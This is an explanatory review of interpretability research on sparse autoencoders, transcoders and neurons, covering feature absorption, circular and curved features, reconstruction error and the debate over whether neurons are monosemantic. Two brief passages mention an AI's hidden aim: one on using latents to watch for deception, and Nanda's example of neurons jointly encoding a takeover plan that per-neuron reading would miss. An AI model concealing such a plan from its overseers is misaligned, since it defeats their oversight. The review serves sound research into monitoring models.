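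The share of latents that are stable depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% were stable after a billion training tokens when 64 latents were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. Predictions from a single run also identified which latents would be stable with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for predictions based only on how often each latent is active. This would save researchers from training dozens of SAEs to identify the stable latents.

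Recurrence across training runs suggests that a latent reflects something in the activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many recurring latents in transcoders align with single neurons. But every run minimises the same loss, so the same error can also recur.

### Splitting and recombining

Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that one latent in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one. A latent for base64, for example, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It may only mean that the larger dictionary describes the same things in more detail.

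Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that this isn't all that happens. They define canonical units as a list of features that is unique (there is only one such list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. For two SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents, the result depended mostly on whether the smaller SAE already had a similar direction. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. Adding one of these usually reduced the error, because it supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, one of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE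 had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Adding most of the other latents to the smaller SAE made the error worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues had to replace the smaller SAE's corresponding latents with them instead. Some of the new latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, so they can't have been finer versions of any single one.

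This can happen, for example, when a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so it needs only one for a blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser and reconstructs the data just as well, but it no longer has a latent for blue. Several researchers had predicted that the sparsity penalty would combine features in this way, even independent ones.

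To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents from about four of its own 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces including scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. It split one for rugby into sports, words beginning with R, and references to Ireland. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

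The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so much of each latent isn't a combination of the pieces it found. A model could also have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and Germany. Still, none of the SAE sizes that Leask and colleagues tried gave a complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

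### A latent for words beginning with S that skips "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a less visible kind of merging. They chose a task with indisputable answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations to recognise each letter, then looked in the public Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent closest to each probe, but no SAE matched the probes' accuracy.

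One latent at layer 3 looked like a clean detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", which the S probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A different latent, which responds to "short" in its various forms, activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent normally would.

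When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they first removed the S probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The latent had taken over representing the first letter, a phenomenon they call feature absorption.

This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. The Gemma Scope SAEs are penalized for each active latent, so using one latent for "short" incurs a smaller penalty than using two. An L1 penalty creates the same incentive. For example, let the parent feature $p$ be "starts with S" and the child feature $c$ be "short". Suppose both have length one and strength one, they are at right angles, and the child occurs only with the parent. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can give the child a merged latent that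 points along $p + c$. That sum has length $\sqrt{2}$ and dictionary directions must have length one, so the merged latent needs a strength of about 1.41 to reproduce it, while separate latents need a total strength of 2.

| Word | Separate latents: strengths | L1 cost | Merged latent: strengths | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" (parent only) | parent 1, child 0 | 1 | parent 1, merged 0 | 1 |
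| "short" (parent and child) | parent 1, child 1 | 2 | parent 0, merged 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second is cheaper whenever the child occurs. It only works if the parent latent stays silent on "short". Its encoder can manage this by comparing the activation vector with $p - c$ instead of $p$:

$$(p - c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

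Chanin and colleagues saw this pattern in an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE learned each feature correctly when the features were independent. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent latent's encoder gained a negative component for the child, and the child latent's decoder direction absorbed the parent feature. If the child also occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent latent activated at about two-thirds of its normal strength when both features were present.

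In the language models, absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but training still favors absorption because TopK limits how many latents can be active at once, and merging two latents frees a place for another.

To detect absorption, one has to start from text that contains the concept and check whether the latent is active. Reading the examples that activate the latent won't reveal it, because they all do begin with S. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) notes that starting from the concept is harder, because somebody first has to find text that contains it. Such text is easy to find for first letters, and a probe trained on labels, the older method, revealed this fault in the newer one. Someone relying on a latent to watch for deception would have no such list of cases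 to check.

### Attempts to fix the dictionary

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. In the design that *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, the subsets that must work on their own are nested, and each consists of the first $m$ latents:

$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. Suppose the latent for words beginning with S is in the first group and the one for "short" comes later. On "short", the first group has a squared error of 1 if the parent latent is active, since only $c$ is missing. If the parent is inactive, $p$ is missing too and the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the first group's error, and this increase can outweigh the gain in sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also credits the design with pushing general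 features into the early latents and reducing absorption.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that a run with a different seed will learn the same ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to improve agreement between runs by regularising the SAE's weights during training.

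Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many runs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. During that training, though, some of the stable directions drifted towards less stable ones, which suggests that the unstable ones help with reconstruction. Pooling also can't remove absorption if all the runs share it.

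### Days of the week in a circle

All these remedies assume that a feature is a direction with a strength. Some concepts don't fit that description easily. The days of the week, for instance, form a cycle, and a model could represent day number $\alpha$ by its position on a circle:

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

This puts Sunday next to Monday, which is impossible if the seven days are in order along a line.

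Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for such features. They first needed a definition, since any two ordinary features span a plane. Their definition excludes a feature if some rotation separates it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

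They sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 groups with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. Some of the plots showed circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, all in the right order. A score based on their definition ranked these groups 9th, 28th and 15th. The SAE had revealed the circles, but only to people who looked at groups of latents, because latents read one by one would have seemed to be about particular days.

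To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama got 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8. The researchers then moved the starting day to a different day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about that different day.

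They also compared the plane the SAE found at layer 8 of Mistral with one from a probe trained on labelled days. The probe's plane worked a little better there, shifting the model's preference by 2.58 points, compared with 2.01 for the SAE's. Two layers earlier, the SAE's plane still shifted it by 2.32 points, while the probe's had no effect. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which an SAE outperforms a supervised method, though it covers one concept in one model.

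Earlier work had given reasons to expect circular features. Small networks trained only on clock-like arithmetic learn them, and Bricken and colleagues had speculated about features with several dimensions. In its 2024 update, Anthropic also argued that the linear representation hypothesis had never required features to be one-dimensional, only that features add together and that scaling one changes only its intensity. A circle can meet both conditions if it shrinks towards zero as the intensity falls, which makes the shape a cone. Engels and colleagues had found that their circles looked like cones.

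The same update proposed testing whether such a circle is continuous by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen something similar, with "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with 22 different clock times. They found the lean, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. The model mostly represented the hour in a separate direction, almost at right angles to the circle. Moving Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along the separate direction changed it by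 one to two hours.

When the day was uncertain, as for a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed at the angle of one of the two days, not between them. In ordinary web text, the vectors formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the effect of the surrounding words. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not extend to a continuous one like colour.

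If a model represents nothing between Monday and Tuesday, a dictionary with seven latents, one for each day, leaves out only the order of the days. Models may not always need that order. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute its answer.

### Counting the characters in a line

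To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, but it receives tokens and no character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The researchers first tried to work without a dictionary, partly to see whether they needed one. They trained probes and swapped activations between prompts, but made almost no progress. They hadn't thought to distinguish the number of characters so far in the line from the line's width, they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at the line breaks, and they looked for a single direction when there wasn't one.

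The researchers then used an attribution graph to find latents that are each active in a certain part of the line. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65. They found ten in all, with wider ranges for higher counts. The examples that activated the latents didn't make their roles clear, so the researchers needed artificial text with known line widths to tell them apart.

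Because neighbours among the ten latents overlap, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that all ten were pieces of one continuous shape. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in those dimensions. A curve is practical for the model because it keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts distinguishable while using only a few dimensions. Spacing 150 counts evenly along one direction would make the last vector 150 times as long as the first, and giving each count its own direction would take many more dimensions.

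Researchers using only a probe could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the count is represented along a straight line, because a linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985 after the first layers.

Erasing the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions badly only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the one for the line width, so that they respond when the end of the line is near. Other heads, which help count the characters, normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of code changes, where the string "@@" is a marker, they sometimes attend to that string instead. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, disrupted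 the prediction of the line break. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

Chris Olah had predicted that curves packed into few dimensions would ripple, and other researchers had since seen ripples in an image network, but nobody had predicted that a language model would count characters this way.

The dictionary made the discovery possible but also made it harder to explain simply. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. A description using ten latents and all their interactions is true, but one using a single curve and a rotation is much shorter. Researchers spent a lot of time finding the curve, and they succeeded because a program can compute the count. Finding such a curve would be much harder for a concept without an obvious scale.

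### Curves as a cause of instability

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at the problem more generally. They found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, and asked how an SAE could represent such a manifold, which here means a smooth curve or surface in the activation space.

An SAE can represent a curve well in two ways. A small group of latents can span the dimensions that contain the curve, with the same latents active at every point. Or many latents can each cover a short stretch, as the ten latents for character counts do, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Sparsity favours tiling because fewer latents need to be active at once. To describe a circle with two axes, an SAE needs four latents, because their strengths can't be negative, and two of them are active for most points on the circle.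 If only seven points matter, seven latents can represent them with one active at a time.

In practice, SAEs mixed the two. Many overlapping latents were active together, some covering a short stretch and others most of the curve, and no single latent revealed the curve's shape. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adds that an SAE can keep reducing its loss slightly by using more latents on a curve, possibly leaving fewer for rarer features.

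Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why different seeds give different latents, because many sets of latents can tile the same curve equally well. It may also explain why steering with a single latent often fails, because pushing along one direction moves the activation off the curve. But curvature can't be the whole explanation, because Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with four straight features at right angles, and SAEs also fail to recover synthetic features that are straight by construction.

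If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher has to put them back together. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this isn't always enough. They look instead at which latents are active at the same time. With $s_i$ equal to 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, they fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

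$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative $J_{ij}$ means that they tend not to be, as with latents for different parts of a curve. On artificial data, groups of strongly coupled latents matched the true curves. On real activations, the method recovered known curves and found new ones without labels. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it unreliable, because many latents help represent more than one thing.

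### What the dictionaries leave out

The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct often matters for the model's performance. GPT-4 performed considerably worse when it ran on reconstructions, and the circuits of Marks and colleagues stopped working without their error terms. By definition, the latents don't show what this remainder contains.

Dictionaries also leave out rare features. In its 2024 update, Anthropic suggested that the vast majority of a model's features could be too rare for any dictionary so far to have captured, though it considered them less important than the common ones. An SAE with 13 million active latents had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street corners. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so a dictionary that covered them all would need at least a hundred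 times as many features. The update compares the missing features to dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its effects.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error one can predict from the activation vector alone, using a linear map:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx A x + b$$

Linear maps from the activation $x$ could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its size. Missing features would produce errors of this kind, because a linear map can read a missing direction from $x$ much as a probe would. Shrinkage would too, because if every reconstruction were 5% too short but otherwise correct, the error would be $0.05x$. The half that a linear map can't predict may have a different cause.

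Larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones. These passages could contain features too rare for SAEs of either size to learn, or have some property that SAEs in general can't capture. Curvature by itself needn't cause much reconstruction error, since the ten latents for character counts reproduced their curve closely, with only slight kinks.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried two ways to reduce the unpredictable half of the error. Replacing the encoder's single step with a more thorough search for the right latents made very little difference, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main problem. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more, which means that some of what looks unexplained at one layer is already in the dictionary of an earlier layer.

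## Neurons re-examined with newer tools

Unlike latents, neurons don't depend on a random seed or on the size of a dictionary. The model runs on them directly, so there is no reconstruction error to explain. Researchers gave up these advantages because most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026 several groups argued that earlier studies had underestimated how interpretable neurons are, partly because of how those studies measured them. One group also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons.

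### Subject-verb agreement in 200 neurons

In their work on subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues did not compare latents with neurons in the strict sense. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

The first was to measure the neurons themselves, before the MLP block's last matrix (the down projection) mixes them. Circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still needed somewhat more units than circuits of latents.

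The second change was a better estimate of how much each neuron matters. The averaged slopes that Marks and colleagues used can be noisy in a deep model. Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass. Like an attribution graph, it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants from the current run. It also corrects for double counting. In Llama's MLP blocks, a neuron's activity is roughly the product of two numbers, $g$ and $u$. If you multiply each number by the slope of the product with respect to it, and add the results, you get twice the right total:

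$$g\,\frac{\partial (gu)}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial (gu)}{\partial u} = gu + ug = 2gu$$

RelP halves the slope at every such product.

With both changes, about 200 of the model's 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, making the circuit about as sparse as one made of SAE latents. The scores were measured on the original model, so RelP's approximations affect only which neurons are chosen. The finding also held when the search used no matched pairs of sentences, which matters because nobody can write neat pairs for most behaviours.

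However, the test sentences all follow four simple templates. A short list of neurons also isn't an explanation, because someone still has to work out what each of the 200 responds to.

### Two reading directions in one neuron

The product of two numbers has another consequence, which is that one neuron can do two separate jobs. Most recent open models use gated MLP blocks like Llama's. Each neuron has two rows of input weights, a gate row $w_g$ and an up row $w_u$, and compares the residual stream's vector $x$ with both:

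$$g = w_g \cdot x, \qquad u = w_u \cdot x, \qquad a = \phi(g)\,u$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activity and $\phi$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to zero when $g$ is clearly negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. A strongly active neuron therefore has $a \approx gu$, which one can rewrite as

$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}$$

$g + u$ is the dot product of $x$ with $w_g + w_u$, and $g - u$ is its dot product with $w_g - w_u$, so the neuron in effect compares $x$ with two new directions. Its activity is strongly positive when $x$ lies mostly along the sum and strongly negative when $x$ lies mostly along the difference. With $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the formula gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6, and with $u = -2$ it gives (1 − 25)/4 = −6.

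Squares are the same for a vector and its opposite, so with squares alone, $g = -3$ and $u = -2$ would also give 6. But the gate is then nearly shut, and with SiLU, a common choice of $\phi$, the real activity is only about 0.3. The neuron therefore responds to only one sign of each of the two directions. Researchers call the two halves of the neuron its poles. The positive pole adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and the negative pole subtracts it.

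The formula is exact for a product, but a neuron only favours these two directions if $g$ and $u$ are similar in size when it is strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this on 300 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and on average the directions roughly matched. They also found that strong positive and strong negative activity are about equally common, and that the two reading directions are close to right angles. (This requires the gate and up rows to have similar lengths, because the dot product of their sum and difference is $\lVert w_g \rVert^2 - \lVert w_u \rVert^2$.)

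A neuron can respond to one subject with positive activations and to an unrelated subject with negative ones. Someone who collects all the inputs that affect it, regardless of sign, may find both subjects and call the neuron polysemantic. Treating the positive and negative activations as separate units removes this kind of mixture without any training.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski made attribution graphs of the same model from latents and from neurons, and found very similar units in both. They then compared the weights, counting a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same pole of the neuron. This hardly ever happens by chance.

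Across 13 public transcoders, the copies supplied between 38% and 83% of all latent activity two-thirds of the way through the model. The table gives the results for four Gemma 3 models, each with a dictionary of about 262,000 latents:

| Model | Copies as a share of the dictionary | Copies as a share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
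| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Copies are rare in these dictionaries but active much more often than other latents. Part of the increase with model size comes from larger models having more neurons while the dictionaries stayed the same size. The early layers had hardly any copies.

A latent that copies a neuron is usually active on about a third as many tokens as the neuron. The neuron's activity alone predicts when the latent is active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977, so many of these latents are little more than a neuron with a threshold.

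Latents that copied neurons were also the most likely to recur after retraining. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed within each pair. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those were copies. Making the dictionary about 30 times as large therefore little more than doubled the number of stable latents.

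They point out that the number of stable latents, 22,000, is close to the number of poles in the layer, 20,480. But fewer than half of those latents are copies, so the totals could be close by chance. The copies also supplied only 13–25% of the activity in these transcoders, far less than in the public ones. The figure of more than half therefore depends on the transcoder's training and on how closely a latent must match a neuron to count as a copy.

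A second test looked at how the block's output changes when its input changes slightly. This is a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, and a transcoder has one too:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} s_i\, d_i\, e_i^{T}$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$ and $s_i$ is the slope of its activation function. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's matrix and the real one was about 0.3. Using only the copies gave the same figure, and using only the other latents gave about 0.05. The other latents help to reproduce the block's output, but they hardly contribute to matching how the block responds to small changes. Even 0.3 is low, so the transcoder as a whole is a poor match on this measure.

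Many of the other latents had barely learned anything. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder directions kept a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the copies had turned completely away from theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active latents had turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they were copies. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder from neuron directions, training reached the same loss sooner, and 92% of latents ended up fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. If two such different dictionaries can reach the same loss, we can't use the loss to tell which is closer to the model's own units.

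Some findings that came from dictionaries are also visible in neurons. Gemma 3 4B has latents for character counts like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and seven of the eight clearest ones at one layer follow the activity of a single neuron. Feucht and colleagues had already traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Transcoder latents that copy those neurons matter just as much, and removing the latents' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. However, nobody had found the character counts by examining neurons, and a counting neuron is much easier to recognise once you know that models count characters.

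### Clear at the top, less clear below

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured readability with a sorting test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to match a further excerpt to one of the two units. Neurons did about as well as latents when the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but with excerpts from the whole range, neurons' scores dropped noticeably and latents' scores dropped less.

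How much this matters depends on whether the weaker activity affects the model's predictions. Keeping only the few dozen strongest neurons in each layer badly damaged Gemma's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept. This brought the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, even though the neurons still reconstructed the block's output less accurately. The comparison is a little uneven because the linear map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, and the public transcoders were not. Still, the result suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

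### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

The claim that drew the most attention came from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire. He had helped make the original case that neurons are polysemantic, and in 2023 he started the OpenAI project that described every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. He thinks networks mostly group related things together, and that neurons look like arbitrary mixtures because of poor tools, poor explanations and badly designed models.

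Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from the 2010s, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it too, but a Dobermann's face does not. The images that don't activate it are important because they show that "V shapes" rules some things out, whereas a vague enough description could unite almost any two images.

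Cammarata describes a language model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this process recursive generalization. The neuron gains new uses during training, each related to an earlier one. Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might find no link between its first use and its last. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's description of another neuron, which responded mostly to "pr" but also to base64 strings and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

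These examples are hand-picked, and an experiment with image networks bears more directly on superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This result goes against superposition, which predicts that smaller networks would pack unrelated features together, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. But Cammarata judged the neurons himself, and a network that sorts images may need to store fewer rare facts than a language model.

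From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Another 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for other models, some with a trillion parameters or more.

### From 1.7% to 90%

By its most generous measure, the 2023 project had found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. It is tempting to put that figure beside the 90%, but almost everything about the measurement had changed:

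| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | whole neuron | each pole separately |
| Question | Does a description predict the neuron's activity on each token? | Does the pole have one main job? |
| Weak activity | lowers the score if the description doesn't predict it | counts only as far as the chosen cut-off |
| Related offshoots | lower the score if the description leaves them out | compatible with one main job |

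Cammarata has also re-examined the 2023 model, GPT-2 XL, with the newer tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points. So most of the difference between 1.7% and 90% appeared without any change of model. The remaining 20 points could come from newer models having cleaner neurons, from counting poles separately, or from some other difference between the two audits. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

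A hypothetical example shows how much the two standards differ. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that, in 1,000 tokens, such a neuron is active at strength 8 on five tokens about the *Titanic*, at strength 2 on 100 tokens about ships and engines, and at zero elsewhere. A judge given the description "the *Titanic*" predicts the five strong tokens perfectly and zero for everything else. The correlation between prediction and activity is only 0.68, below the 0.8 threshold that OpenAI used for one of its counts. By the 2026 standard, though, this neuron has one main function and a few related ones.

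Both standards are reasonable, but the older one requires a nearly complete account of when a neuron is active, while the newer one requires a recognisable central pattern in its activity. Mowshowitz, who thinks highly of the work, also says that the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK reports that he also found it too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. "Do it yourself" and "iy" are a fair test of this objection. They share a history, but that doesn't help if a later layer's computation depends on which of the two is present.

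In a long note on the essay's 90% figure, Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions. He writes that the figure depends on the cut-off for weak activity and on what counts as a single thing, and that he included it because early readers wanted a rough number. (For strong activity in small samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.) He thinks it matters much more why several things share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, a researcher can study the neuron directly. If they share it only because they rarely occur together, the researcher has to untangle them first. This reasonably answers the complaint about counting, although someone still has to decide what "related" means.

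Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Reading each neuron separately would not reveal this. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so researchers cannot check every combination. Cammarata hopes the work will get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. Nanda's worry also applies to dictionaries, which have many more units and leave out some of the activity.

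### Predicting what a neuron will do

The essay is informal, and its sceptics wanted a technical study before accepting it. Goodfire published one in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks (the experts).

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activity to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends mostly on the strong activity, which is also the easiest to interpret. That still leaves many neurons to interpret. In the previous version of this model, each token passes through 4,096 expert neurons per layer. If that hasn't changed, the remaining 7.8% is about 320 neurons per layer, several times the 30 to 60 active latents that Google recommends for its Gemma 3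 dictionaries.

Next, they sorted each neuron's activity into modes according to the circuit involved, that is, which earlier units drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than any other. This partly answers Nanda, because two uses of a neuron count as the same if the model processes them the same way, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether their topics are related. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

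AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Three tests of the descriptions gave these results:

- A language model with only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When a language model simulated the neuron's strong activity from the description, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
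- A language model could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the weakest, since random text makes even an overly broad description look good. Text written to fit other neurons' descriptions would be a harder control, and neurons did badly on that in the clinical-trial audit *SAE-Audit*. The simulation test is much more convincing because it takes account of the neuron's effect on the model's output, like the score that Bills and colleagues found too expensive for regular use. But it covers only strong activity, so the neurons' behaviour at lower levels is still mostly unexplained.

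### Reading neurons by what they write

Researchers can also interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, rather than by what activates it. Each neuron always adds the same output vector, multiplied by its activity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which identifies the words that a direction makes the model more likely to say later. Their work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested three common objections to studying neurons.

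Neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may be responding to inputs that share an output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The output is "John" in both cases, but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

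That figure measures whether a neuron's output has one meaning, whereas the older ratings judged what activates it. A neuron with two unrelated triggers can still pass this test, so the result doesn't show that earlier researchers were wrong about what activates neurons. It suggests that many of them were studying neurons' inputs, which are more confusing than their outputs.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If meanings changed from layer to layer, a researcher would have to learn a new code for each layer.

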